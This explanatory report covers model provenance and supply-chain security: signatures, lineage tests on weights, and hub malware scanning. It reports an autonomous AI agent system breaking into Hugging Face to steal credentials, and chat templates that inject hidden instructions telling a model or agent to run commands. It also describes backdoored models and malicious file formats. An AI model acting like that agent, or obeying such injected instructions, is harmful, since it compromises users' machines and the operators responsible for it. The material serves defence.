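Signing a model works much like signing a software package. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a fingerprint for every file in the model's folder and signs the list of fingerprints, either through Sigstore or with a key that the publisher keeps. A downloader computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the signed list, and the comparison fails if even one weight has changed.

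A valid signature proves that somebody in control of a particular identity signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove how the model behaves or that the model card lists every parent. Even if the card is among the signed files, what it says can still be false. If the hobbyist behind Heron-Ward had secretly mixed in a third model, the signature would still be valid.

A signature also protects against impersonation only if users know whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their repository as Open-OSS, and the signature would have helped only users who knew to look for OpenAI's. A signature stays valid wherever the files are copied, so a user could check a copy of Heron on ModelScope against the identity of the company that made it. However, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that npm and PyPI attestations identify the publisher but not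 the registry that distributed the file.

Many people who run models on their own computers use a repackaged copy, which the original developer's signature does not match. Software packages mostly avoid this problem. An npm package, for example, normally reaches the user as the exact file its maintainer published. The redistributor of a model can sign the repackaged copy, but that signature only proves who repackaged it. To link the copy to the original model, the redistributor would have to record which version they used and how they converted it, and someone would have to check that record.

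This record is usually kept in a bill of materials, which in software is a structured list of a product's components with their origins and licences. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI that can list base models and training datasets. For Heron-Ward, the list should identify both parents, ideally by fingerprint rather than name.

A program can generate such a list from a model card in seconds, but it repeats the card's errors and omissions. Sometimes it can't read the card at all. Stalnaker and colleagues could not get 7,258 cards through Hugging Face's normal API, nearly always because the owner required visitors to accept terms first. Models from Google and Meta, and their derivatives, were prominent among these.

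A training attestation would be stronger evidence because it comes from the service that ran the training. The service would sign a statement listing the fingerprints of the base model, the data and code used, and the finished model. This would make an undeclared parent harder to hide, but somebody could still merge two models at home, upload the result under an innocent name and give the service that as the base model. The TanStack attack is also a warning that such a service has to isolate its customers' jobs properly. People who fine-tune on their own graphics card couldn't get this kind of attestation, because no outside service runs their training.

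It is unclear how many models have any of these records in 2026, but outside a few large companies the share is probably small. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. On Hugging Face, the best clue is that uploaders rarely include even a licence file, which takes less effort because it only means copying a page of text. Jewitt and colleagues found one in only 4.2% of permissively labelled models. Training attestations are probably rarer than signatures, since they need the cooperation of whoever runs the computers.

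### Checking records without trusting the hub

In July 2026, Hugging Face's users had a practical reason to want independent records. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The system collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

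Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with public models. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, which it said it had verified as clean. It may have had good grounds for both claims, but outsiders can't easily check the one about the models. Hugging Face stores the weights, the fingerprints displayed beside them and the history of changes, and an intruder with enough access could alter all three together. People who had kept a copy or fingerprint of a model from before the attack could compare it with the current file, but only for the models they had kept.

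With a signature, anyone could make the comparison, provided the signing key is kept off the hub. An intruder or someone with a stolen Hugging Face password could replace Heron's weights but could not sign the replacement in the company's name. If the signature also covered the model card, the same check would reveal an altered parent or licence field.

The intruder could still delete the signature and hope that nobody remembers it, or put back an older version of Heron that has a known fault and a valid signature. To notice either, the downloader needs information from another source, such as a page on the company's own site that gives the current version and its fingerprint. Software that loads models could also record that earlier versions of Heron were signed and refuse an unsigned one, as pnpm does for packages. This would presumably cause false alarms whenever a legitimate developer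 forgot to sign.

If Nvidia completes its purchase, rival developers would also benefit from independent records, which their users could check without asking Nvidia.

Records of a model's origin should be verifiable without the hub that hosts it, at least for widely used base models, whose faults can spread to thousands of derivatives. The extra work is harder to justify for a hobbyist's single upload.

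### A merge with three parents

Suppose a small company wants to use Heron-Clinic, a merged model, in a paid product. The model's maker has labelled it Apache 2.0 and signed all its files, including a model card that lists three parent models and their fingerprints.

| Parent | Publisher's signature | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Heron-Nurse | Valid, from the hospital group | Apache 2.0 |
| Heron-Law | Valid, from a university | No commercial use |
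| Heron-Talk | None, anonymous account | MIT |

The company first checks the signature on Heron-Clinic itself. The signature is valid, so the files are exactly what the maker signed, and the list of parents is the maker's claim rather than something a third party added later.

Next the company downloads the parents. The fingerprints of Heron-Nurse and Heron-Law match the list, and their signatures belong to the hospital group and the university. Heron-Talk's fingerprint also matches, so it is the file the maker listed. But nobody vouches for where that file came from, and the maker's signature on the merge doesn't change that. If the anonymous account had deleted Heron-Talk, the company would have no file to check against the listed fingerprint.

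A program can find the licence problem without looking at any weights. Heron-Law's licence bans commercial use, but Heron-Clinic's label permits it. A licence on model weights may or may not be enforceable, but the company should not rely on the label. It should ask the university for permission or choose another model.

The maker could have listed both licences, as some people do. Stalnaker and colleagues traced a real merge of two models, one under Apache 2.0 and the other under a non-commercial licence. Its maker had entered both licence codes, and they concluded that the maker probably meant both sets of terms to apply. Hugging Face's licence field can't express this, so another user could take the two codes as a choice and pick Apache 2.0.

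The list of parents may also be incomplete, and here merges have an advantage over fine-tunes, because it is cheap to make them again. Say the maker has published the recipe: 50% Heron-Nurse, 30% Heron-Law and 20% Heron-Talk. If a particular weight is 0.40 in the first, 0.10 in the second and −0.20 in the third, the merge should have

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.20) = 0.19

in the same position. The company's computer can repeat this for all eight billion weights. If every one matches, the three listed files fully account for Heron-Clinic, and there is no room for a fourth parent in the final mixture.

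A mismatch would prove much less, because it could come from a different version of the merging software or a different way of rounding as well as from a hidden parent. Package verifiers have the same trouble. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt packages from their public source code and got a match in roughly 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds, depending on the registry, even though they ignored differences that don't affect the code. They traced most of the mismatches to causes such as unrecorded versions of the build tools. Repackaged copies are about as easy to remake as merges. The company would need the training data and a good deal of computing time to remake a fine-tune, and it would probably still get slightly different weights.

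Even with a perfect match, the company knows very little about Heron-Talk, which makes up a fifth of the mixture. Heron-Talk could be a merge that includes a non-commercial model, or somebody could have trained it to give dangerous advice about medicines. The declared record ends with an anonymous account and an MIT label, so any further evidence about Heron-Talk's ancestry would have to come from its weights.

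## Checking parentage from the weights

A model's weights can often show where it came from, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same data. Ritch compared a small Qwen base model with the version that Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions, and found that a typical weight matrix differed by about 9% of its size.

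A fine-tune also mostly keeps the order of its parent's neurons, and so do its own fine-tunes, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out. Each layer of a model has thousands of neurons, and swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Their order therefore depends on the random values the weights had before training. The 500th neuron in Heron-Nurse does roughly the same job as the 500th in Heron, but the 500th in an unrelated model could do anything.

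### Measuring similarity

The basic comparison takes the same weight matrix from two models, writes each as a long list of numbers, and computes the cosine similarity of the lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 9% in a direction unrelated to the original, the child's cosine with its parent is still 0.996. An independently trained model would score close to 0.

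Comparing raw weights identifies a model's family but reveals little about its place within it, since nearly every member has a cosine similarity close to 1 with the others. An examiner can learn more by subtracting a common ancestor P from two models, A and B, and comparing only the changes, cos(A − P, B − P).

Suppose that Heron has just two weights. Heron-Nurse changes them by (0.2, 0), and the Heron-Noir adapter changes them by (0, 0.2). Heron-Ward, the average of the two, changes them by (0.1, 0.1). Its cosine with Heron-Nurse is

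(0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.141) = 0.71

and its cosine with Heron-Noir is the same. Heron-Nurse and Heron-Noir have a cosine of 0 with each other, so they share nothing beyond Heron, yet Heron-Ward shares a good deal with both. With two weights this could be a coincidence. With eight billion, a model would hardly ever land between two unrelated fine-tunes by accident, so the pattern is good evidence that Heron-Ward contains material from both.

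The cosine doesn't show how the material got there. Some people merge models by adding the changes in full instead of averaging them, which gives (0.2, 0.2) and again a cosine of 0.71 with each parent. Training Heron-Nurse further on the novelist's data might also lead to nearly the same point, without any merging. The length of the change distinguishes the average (0.14) from the sum (0.28), but not the sum from the further training.

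The examiner also needs the right models for comparison. Without Heron-Noir, the examiner has only a cosine of 0.71 with Heron-Nurse, which an ordinary child of Heron-Nurse could also have. Using the wrong ancestor as the starting point is just as misleading. Measured from Heron-Nurse, the change to Heron is (−0.2, 0) and the change to Heron-Noir is (−0.2, 0.2), which gives a cosine of 0.71 even though no merge is involved.

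In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) ran a small experiment with real models. They averaged each pair of three unrelated image-recognition models, fine-tuned the results, and identified both parents of every merge, though they had only three candidates to choose from. The mixing proportions were harder to determine. One equal mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with one parent and 0.19 with the other, presumably because the first parent's weights were much larger.

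### Testing whether two models are related

A cosine similarity alone doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by shuffling neurons. If two models started from independent random weights, the order of the neurons in one is unrelated to the order in the other, so shuffling one model's neurons shouldn't tend to make the pair more or less similar. The test shuffles them 99 times and measures the similarity each time. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, which means that unrelated models would produce this result only once in a hundred tests. A faster version, which can produce far smaller p-values, pairs each neuron with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matches fall in the same order.

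Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had tiny p-values, many of them below the smallest number a computer normally stores. The related models included Llemma, a fine-tune of CodeLlama, itself a fine-tune of Llama 2. The training between Llama 2 and Llemma used about 750 billion tokens (pieces of words), more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models of another design on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no relationship.

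Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models did.

A tiny p-value rules out chance but doesn't show how two models are related. The test found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B. That result alone is consistent with Miqu descending from Llama 2, Llama 2 descending from Miqu, or both descending from a third model.

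The exact test also assumes that nobody has rearranged the weights. *SELF* (2025) explains that reordering a model's neurons doesn't change its behaviour but makes a plain comparison of weights fail. *SELF* therefore builds its fingerprint from singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and stay the same when its rows and columns are reordered. *FNF* (2026) compares the models' internal activity instead. It still found shared origins after reordering and rescaling, and it linked Solar-10.7B to Mistral-7B even though Solar's developers had expanded Mistral's 32 layers to 48.

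Zhu and colleagues' second test uses two matrices found in each layer of most current language models. The neurons in both matrices must be in the same order for the model to work. The test matches the neurons of two models using one matrix, then the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In related models they agree even if someone has shuffled the neurons. The scores were close to zero for every related pair and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs, as p-values should be. The researchers then replaced and retrained these parts of a Llama 2 fine-tune, one layer at a time, and the test still detected the relationship every time. Unlike the first test, this one has no mathematical guarantee, so the only support for its scores is experimental.

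### Telling parent from child

Cosine similarity and weight distance are the same in both directions, so neither shows which of two models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, argue that similarity is therefore not enough to decide who holds the rights to a model or to trace a fault passed from parent to child.

MoTHer, a method by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, recovers a whole family tree, including which model descends from which. It first links models whose weights are close together. In one family of 21 models, the distance between weights correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between models in the tree. To tell parent from child, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, which usually falls during fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the tree with the smallest total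 distance, adding a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way.

The researchers tested MoTHer on more than 500 image-recognition models they had fine-tuned themselves. It recovered between 94% and 100% of links when every model in a collection had the same kind of fine-tuning. For collections that mixed adapters with full fine-tunes, the paper gives both 83% and 90%. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 below version 1.3 instead of beside it. The examiner has to know beforehand which kind of training each model received, however, because kurtosis rises during general training.

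MoTHer did much worse on language models from Hugging Face. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ways of telling parent from child on 176 models in 16 families in *Witness Overlap*. MoTHer's kurtosis rule was right 74% of the time, and an older rule based on the size of the weights was right 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Their own method was right in 95.3% of decisions.

It uses the effect that made the wrong ancestor misleading in the Heron example. Measured from Heron, the changes to Heron-Nurse and Heron-Noir have a cosine of 0. Measured from Heron-Nurse, the changes to Heron and Heron-Noir have a cosine of 0.71, because both begin by undoing the nurses' training. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. If ρ is the cosine between the two fine-tunes' changes from their parent, and λ is the length of the child's change divided by the length of the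 other fine-tune's change, then

cosine measured from the parent = ρ

cosine measured from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

With ρ = 0 and λ = 1, the second line gives 0.71. The rule works when ρ is less than λ/2, so it can fail if the child has changed very little or if the two fine-tunes learned similar things. In the real families, the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

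The method always needs a third relative for comparison. Using every available relative instead of one raised its accuracy to 99.4%. But the 95.3% applies to pairs already known to be parent and child, and the researchers identified those pairs from the parents declared on Hugging Face, some of which are wrong. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings was harder, with an average accuracy of 82% across the two kinds. For a merge of two fine-tunes from one family, the method usually placed the merge after the original base model, but it doesn't identify the two fine-tunes.

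Sometimes the examiner has no weights, for instance when a company has paid a contractor for a fine-tune and can reach the model only through the contractor's server. For such cases, Ogawa and colleagues use the probabilities a model gives to particular texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and the model's children inherit some of that rise. On 25 small families built for the test, their main method chose the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with similar ones. A dishonest contractor is unlikely to hand over the training examples, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) makes the same objection to an earlier method. An examiner who can get the weights should use them, because plain weight distance found every link in the 25 families, though not which model was the parent.

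### Comparing models of different shapes

Most of these comparisons need matrices of the same size, so they don't work on a model that someone has shrunk or given a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Ritch's Spanner avoids this requirement by describing each layer through its effect on tokens in both models' vocabularies. The result is an angle between 0 radians, for models with the same underlying weights, and about 1.57, for unrelated ones. Reordering the neurons does not change the angle.

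The angle also gives an idea of what has happened to a model:

| Relationship | Typical Spanner distance |
|---|---|
| Copy rounded to 8 bits per weight | 0.02 |
| Copy rounded to 4 bits per weight | 0.26 |
| Fine-tune and parent | 0.14 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 0.15 |
| Model with narrower layers and its original | 1.06 |
| Model after long further general training and its original | 1.44 |
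| Model trained on another's outputs, and that other model | 1.57 |

Each of the first two rows comes from a single model, and the overlap between the other rows matters more than the exact values. A 4-bit copy can be further from its original than a fine-tune is, so distance alone isn't enough to identify what kind of derivative a model is.

Ritch reports Spanner's accuracy mostly as AUROC, the probability that a related pair gets a smaller distance than an unrelated one. Spanner scored 0.991 on another team's set of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, while that team's own method, AWM, scored a perfect 1. It scored 0.889 on a harder set, where the "related" models belonged to the same product series but had mostly been trained separately. In a third test, it found 82 of 83 known parent-child pairs and wrongly matched 1% of models from different laboratories.

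The pair it missed was Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then training it at length on the larger model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues' second test did find this relationship and showed which of the larger model's layers went into the smaller one. A large Spanner distance is therefore weak evidence of independence, at least for a model retrained this much.

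Ritch also checked 101 parents declared on Hugging Face. In two cases, the model looked unrelated to its declared parent. One of these has "0.5B" in its name, but its declared parent has a billion weights, so its maker probably did more than fine-tune it. In several others, the declared parent was a relative but another model was much closer. For example, eight models that listed the instruction-following Qwen3-1.7B as their parent were almost identical to the base version. Ritch doesn't conclude that any of the labels are definitely wrong, and most of the discrepancies look more like carelessness than fraud.

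MoTHer, Witness Overlap and the method of Ogawa and colleagues can tell parent from child, but the first two need models of the same shape. Spanner, the independence tests, *SELF* and *FNF* do not show which model is the parent. The practical order is to find the family with Spanner or an independence test, then work out which model is the parent within it.

### Tracing images to a model family

An investigator who finds a set of deepfakes may have no access to the model or its weights. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, try to identify the model family from the images alone. They run the images through an existing detector of AI-generated pictures and average its internal measurements over the set to get the model's fingerprint.

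The test covered 13 public image models and five merges with a documented family tree. Over the 153 possible pairs, the distance between fingerprints had a moderate correlation of 0.46 with the number of steps between the models in the tree. The method traced lightly changed descendants to the right base model in 551 of 576 sets of images, but it did so in only 1 of 360 for models that people had fine-tuned heavily towards a style such as anime.

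Merges fell between their parents in the right order, but mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% of one parent lay only 14%, 29% and 47% of the way towards it. Part of the fingerprint comes from the decoder, the component that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the decoder from version 2.1, the method attributed all 24 sets of its images to version 2.1.

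Compression and resizing also affect the method's accuracy. The researchers set it to mistake a known model for an unknown one at most 5% of the time. The actual rate was 2% when they calibrated it on images processed the same way as the test images, and 35% when they used unprocessed ones. An investigator who knows how a platform processes uploads could use the method to guess the base model behind a set of deepfakes. Identifying which of the tens of thousands of celebrity adapters on Civitai was used is much harder.

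### Checking a whole hub

Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generation models on 23 November 2026, according to Ritch. Comparing each of them with every other would take

441,895 × 441,894 / 2 ≈ 98 billion comparisons.

Spanner makes one compact summary of each model and then compares the summaries in milliseconds. Ritch estimates that processing 1,000 models of eight billion weights takes about 17 hours on one rented machine and costs $30, not counting downloads. Nearly all of the cost is for the summaries, so summarising 441,895 models of this size would cost about $13,000. Comparing all 98 billion pairs, at one millisecond each, would take one such machine three years and cost another $49,000. A large hub could afford this, but not AWM, which does most of its work separately for each pair. At Ritch's price of $3,704 for 1,000 models, comparing all the pairs with AWM would cost more than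 $700 million.

False matches are a bigger obstacle than cost. A method that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs would produce nearly a billion false matches in 98 billion comparisons, too many to check by hand.

A shortlist helps with both problems. Most declared derivatives descend from a small number of popular base models, so a hub could compare each upload with, say, 500 of them. Checking the existing models would then take 221 million comparisons, or about two and a half days on one machine, and checking a new upload would take half a second. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, and they suggest narrowing the search using upload dates and the typical patterns of duplicates and quantized copies. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each layer to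 a single number, so a model with 32 layers becomes a list of 32 numbers that a hub could put in an ordinary search index.

Pairs on a shortlist still need a stricter test. When Li and colleagues tried an earlier test, based on models' outputs, on 2,400 unrelated pairs, it wrongly matched only one. At that rate, 221 million comparisons would still give about 92,000 false matches. A hub could run one of the independence tests on every pair that the quick search finds. These tests give such small p-values for real relatives that the hub can set a very strict threshold.

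### Parents that the methods miss

Enough further training can erase a model's resemblance to its parent. Ritch compared two training runs of a small research model, Pythia, that had the same starting weights and nearly the same data. The Spanner distance between them grew from 0 to 1.46 within the first 4,000 of 143,000 training steps and ended at 1.55, close to the value for unrelated models. These runs began from random weights, which change much faster than trained ones, so an ordinary fine-tune is unlikely to drift that far, though a company with the money to retrain a model at length might manage it.

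Deliberate disguise is harder to assess because researchers can test only the disguises they think of. Ritch did not test Spanner against anyone trying to hide a model's origin, and Li and colleagues say their validation did not cover tampering. Zhu and colleagues simulated only one kind of opponent. A match is still good evidence after an attempt at disguise, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that someone with the skill and motive to hide a copy did not make one.

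Distillation trains a new model on another's outputs without copying any weights, so comparing weights cannot detect it. Comparing outputs is inconclusive too. In Ritch's tests of an output-based method, distilled models had a median distance of 0.99 from the models they imitated, while unrelated models from the same laboratory had a median of 0.78. High similarity may only mean that one laboratory trained both models on similar data.

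A parent model may be unavailable for comparison because it has been deleted or is gated, meaning that outsiders need the owner's permission to download it. A method that has to fit every model into a tree, as MoTHer does, will then attach the child to its nearest available relative and so report a grandparent or sibling as its parent. A hub could largely avoid this by making a compact summary of every model at upload and keeping it after the model is deleted. For Spanner, the hub would also have to fix the list of shared tokens in advance, because changing the list means remaking all the summaries.

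### Proof for a takedown or a licence claim

Suppose a university published Heron-Law under a non-commercial licence and suspects that Heron-Talk, uploaded anonymously under an MIT licence, is a copy of Heron-Law with some further training. An independence test gives a p-value close to zero. This is the chance that unrelated models would look at least this similar, not the chance that the uploader is innocent. Both models could have been fine-tuned separately from Heron, in which case the university has no claim over Heron-Talk.

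The university should therefore subtract Heron's weights and show that Heron-Talk contains Heron-Law's own changes. It should run the same comparison on other fine-tunes of Heron trained on legal texts, because similar data might change two models' weights in similar ways. It also has to show that Heron-Law came first. Witness Overlap can give evidence of this, but its method gets one decision in twenty wrong, so a dated record, such as the public log entry for a signature, would be more convincing. If Heron-Talk is a merge, the university needs to show that Heron-Law was one of the models merged, and the published methods are weakest at this.

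A hub needs less evidence for an action that is easy to undo. A Spanner match with a 1% false positive rate is enough to ask an uploader to explain or correct a declared parent. It isn't enough for removal, since a hub that checked 100,000 honest models at that rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Before removing a model over its licence, the hub should have a match on a much stricter test of relatedness, separate evidence of which model was derived from the other, and an answer from the uploader.

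Safety problems can justify faster action. If Heron-Law were found to contain a hidden instruction to give dangerous advice, the hub could reasonably suspend downloads of Heron-Talk based on the match and investigate afterwards. It would still have to test Heron-Talk, because further training may have removed the fault.

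## Scanning uploaded files for malicious code

Comparing weights can show that an upload descends from Qwen, but not whether it contains code that steals users' passwords. To find such code, a hub has to examine everything in the repository, including the scripts, settings and chat template that come with the weights. Package registries have had this problem for longer, and researchers have measured how attackers get malicious code into them and how well scanners detect it.

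### How malicious packages arrive and how long they stay

Many attackers use typosquatting, which means publishing a package under a name similar to a popular one and waiting for programmers to mistype the popular name. Others steal a maintainer's credentials and publish a bad version of a package that people already use, as the npm worms did. A slower method is to publish a useful package, or take over an abandoned one, and add malicious code in a later update.

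*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) covers 651 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. Other people had already reported 312 of them, and the researchers found the other 339 by scanning more than a million packages. Typosquatting and hijacked accounts were the most common routes of attack, and the attackers most often wanted to steal information or open a back door into the victim's machine.

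About 20% of the malicious packages had stayed up for more than 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. Over half the sample was malware that nobody had noticed until the researchers looked for it, so the figure doesn't show that registries typically took that long to act. At the time, the three registries did little or no review before publishing packages. After the researchers reported the malware, PyPI removed all 7 of its packages and RubyGems removed 252 of 291, but npm removed only 19 of 41.

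Attacks on popular packages can now end much faster. The TanStack attack, for example, was discovered in 20 minutes. But TanStack has many users, and Duan and colleagues found signs that a large user base helps end an attack sooner. A malicious package that hardly anyone installs could still last a long time.

### How well package detectors work

PyPI piloted a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025). In *One Detector Fits All*, they test a detector meant to avoid this problem. They set its false positive rate to 0.1%, so it should wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless packages.

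Over 37 days the detector checked 91,949 packages, or about 2,500 a day. On an average day it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alerts were right. That share depends as much on how common malware is on PyPI as on the detector. Roughly one package in a thousand was malicious, about the same as the false positive rate, so there were nearly as many false alerts as true ones. If malware had been ten times rarer, only about one alert in ten would have been right.

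A company that checks only the packages it uses can tolerate a much higher false positive rate. The researchers also monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company with the false positive rate set to 10%, and got 1.24 false alarms a day.

Detectors are easier to fool than these results suggest. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised the code in malicious packages without changing what it did, the packages got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training a detector on disguised examples made it 2.5 times more robust, but slightly worse at detecting undisguised malware.

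Most attackers, however, don't disguise their code. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages and found that 80.3% of the malicious ones used no evasion. They attribute this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. If so, attackers would probably put more effort into disguise once a registry or hub started scanning seriously.

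Apart from the two best tools, precision ranged from 50% to nearly 100% and recall from 44% to 99%. The researchers attribute most of this variation to the difficulty of telling attacks from ordinary build scripts, since both can contain the same command to start another program. The best tool, IntelGuard, looks up reports of known malware for comparison before its language model judges the code. Another tool used the same model without the reports, and its recall was 49 percentage points lower.

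Detectors also become less effective over time. One machine-learning tool's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023. Researchers found that the malware had become simpler over that period, which made it harder to tell apart from ordinary code.

Nearly half the packages in this test were malicious, which makes the tools look better than they would on a real registry. A tool with 95% precision and 95% recall in the test would have caught 6,099 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 321 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.4%. At PyPI's volume of about 2,500 packages a day, that rate would produce about 110 false alarms daily. The real number would probably be lower, because the harmless packages in the test were popular, and popular packages set off more false alarms than average.

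### How a model's files can carry an attack

The oldest route for malicious code is pickle, the default format for saving weights in PyTorch, which is the most widely used software for training models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can run other code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading such a file can therefore start an attack. In March 2026 someone uploaded a supposed Qwen2 model that contained no weights, only a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes that gave the attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the upload was online for three days and was downloaded 108 times.

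Python scripts in the repository can also carry malicious code. Some models have unusual designs that standard software can't run, so their makers supply the missing code, and the user must turn on a setting called "trust_remote_code" to run it. This gives the model's author the same power over the user's machine as the author of any other program the user runs. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined this practice on five model-sharing platforms, including ModelScope, in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, and describe it as a critical security concern.

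Leaving the setting off should prevent this, but some bugs can bypass it. In June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, through which a malicious configuration file could run code even with the setting off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The next month Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three similar flaws in Hugging Face's library for image generators. A hub can't fix these flaws by scanning alone, since users also have to update their software.

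A chat template can do harm without starting another program, because it can add instructions to the conversation that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security described this attack before anyone had reported it in use. It also warned that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a malicious one, so a scanner has to read the template inside the file.

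Düzgün explains that common programs for running models locally confine the template to a restricted environment where it can't start other programs, so the attacker needs outside help. The added instructions might tell the model to show the user a command to run, or tell an AI agent with access to the machine to run one itself.

Finally, a file can carry data that the program loading it never reads. GGUF is the usual format for repackaged copies that run on home computers. A GGUF file starts with a header that lists where each block of weights is, and programs read those blocks and ignore anything after the last one. An attacker can put a complete program there without affecting the model. The hidden program reaches the victim's disk with the download but does nothing until something extracts it.

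### What the safetensors format prevents

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as an alternative to pickle. It stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their layout, and loading it doesn't run instructions from the file. The loader also rejects a file if the weights don't fill it exactly, which rules out a hidden program at the end.

That deals with only the weights file. A safetensors model still has a chat template, usually in a separate file, and may come with Python scripts. Researchers also showed in 2021 that someone can hide data in the weights themselves by making tiny changes to the numbers, and the format doesn't prevent this. As with data hidden in the space at the end of a GGUF file, another program would have to extract the data before it could do anything.

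Like safetensors, GGUF doesn't run code when loaded, so its main weakness by comparison is that it allows extra data. The maintainers of GGUF software could fix this by adopting the safetensors rule against extra data. Hubs could also apply the rule to uploads without waiting for the maintainers.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face runs several scanners. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, updated it for the hub so that it recognises files that could run code when loaded.

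The hub may not scan every file. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the hub's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 gigabytes. A user of the hub's forum had already pointed out the same limit in the program itself, in a post titled *ClamAV*. Larger models are often split into several files, but a single GGUF file can exceed the limit, as the laptop version of Heron-Ward would.

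Hugging Face also lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls and flags any that are on a list of known dangerous ones. ReversingLabs points out that such a list can miss others, and that researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code and weren't on it. The scanner also had trouble with damaged pickle files, which can still do harm. ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the hub had not marked as unsafe. In a screenshot described in heise online's *Hugging Face*, two other scanners had found no problem, and the pickle scanner apparently hadn't recognised the file as a pickle.

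A list of permitted functions would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would catch functions nobody had thought to forbid. But it would also flag harmless models that use unusual functions.

Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, supply further scanners. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a tool that looks for attacks in pickle and other model formats and draws on reports from outside bug hunters. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, code inside a model file isn't always malicious, so JFrog's tool analyses the code it finds, which is meant to reduce false alarms. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* adds that the tool may flag a model that Hugging Face doesn't label "Dangerous", and vice versa.

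When a scan finds an unsafe file, the hub shows a warning on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the file. Many developers load models by putting the repository's name in a script, so they may never visit the page and see the warning.

### The counterfeit Qwen2 models

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face from seven accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the company's findings. The attacker presented the uploads as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Anyone who loaded one with "trust_remote_code" switched on got a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also opened a back door.

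The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for one that contained no model. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed the attack because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and it was an ordinary Python script whose behaviour they didn't recognise. Pluto found the first wave of uploads only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days.

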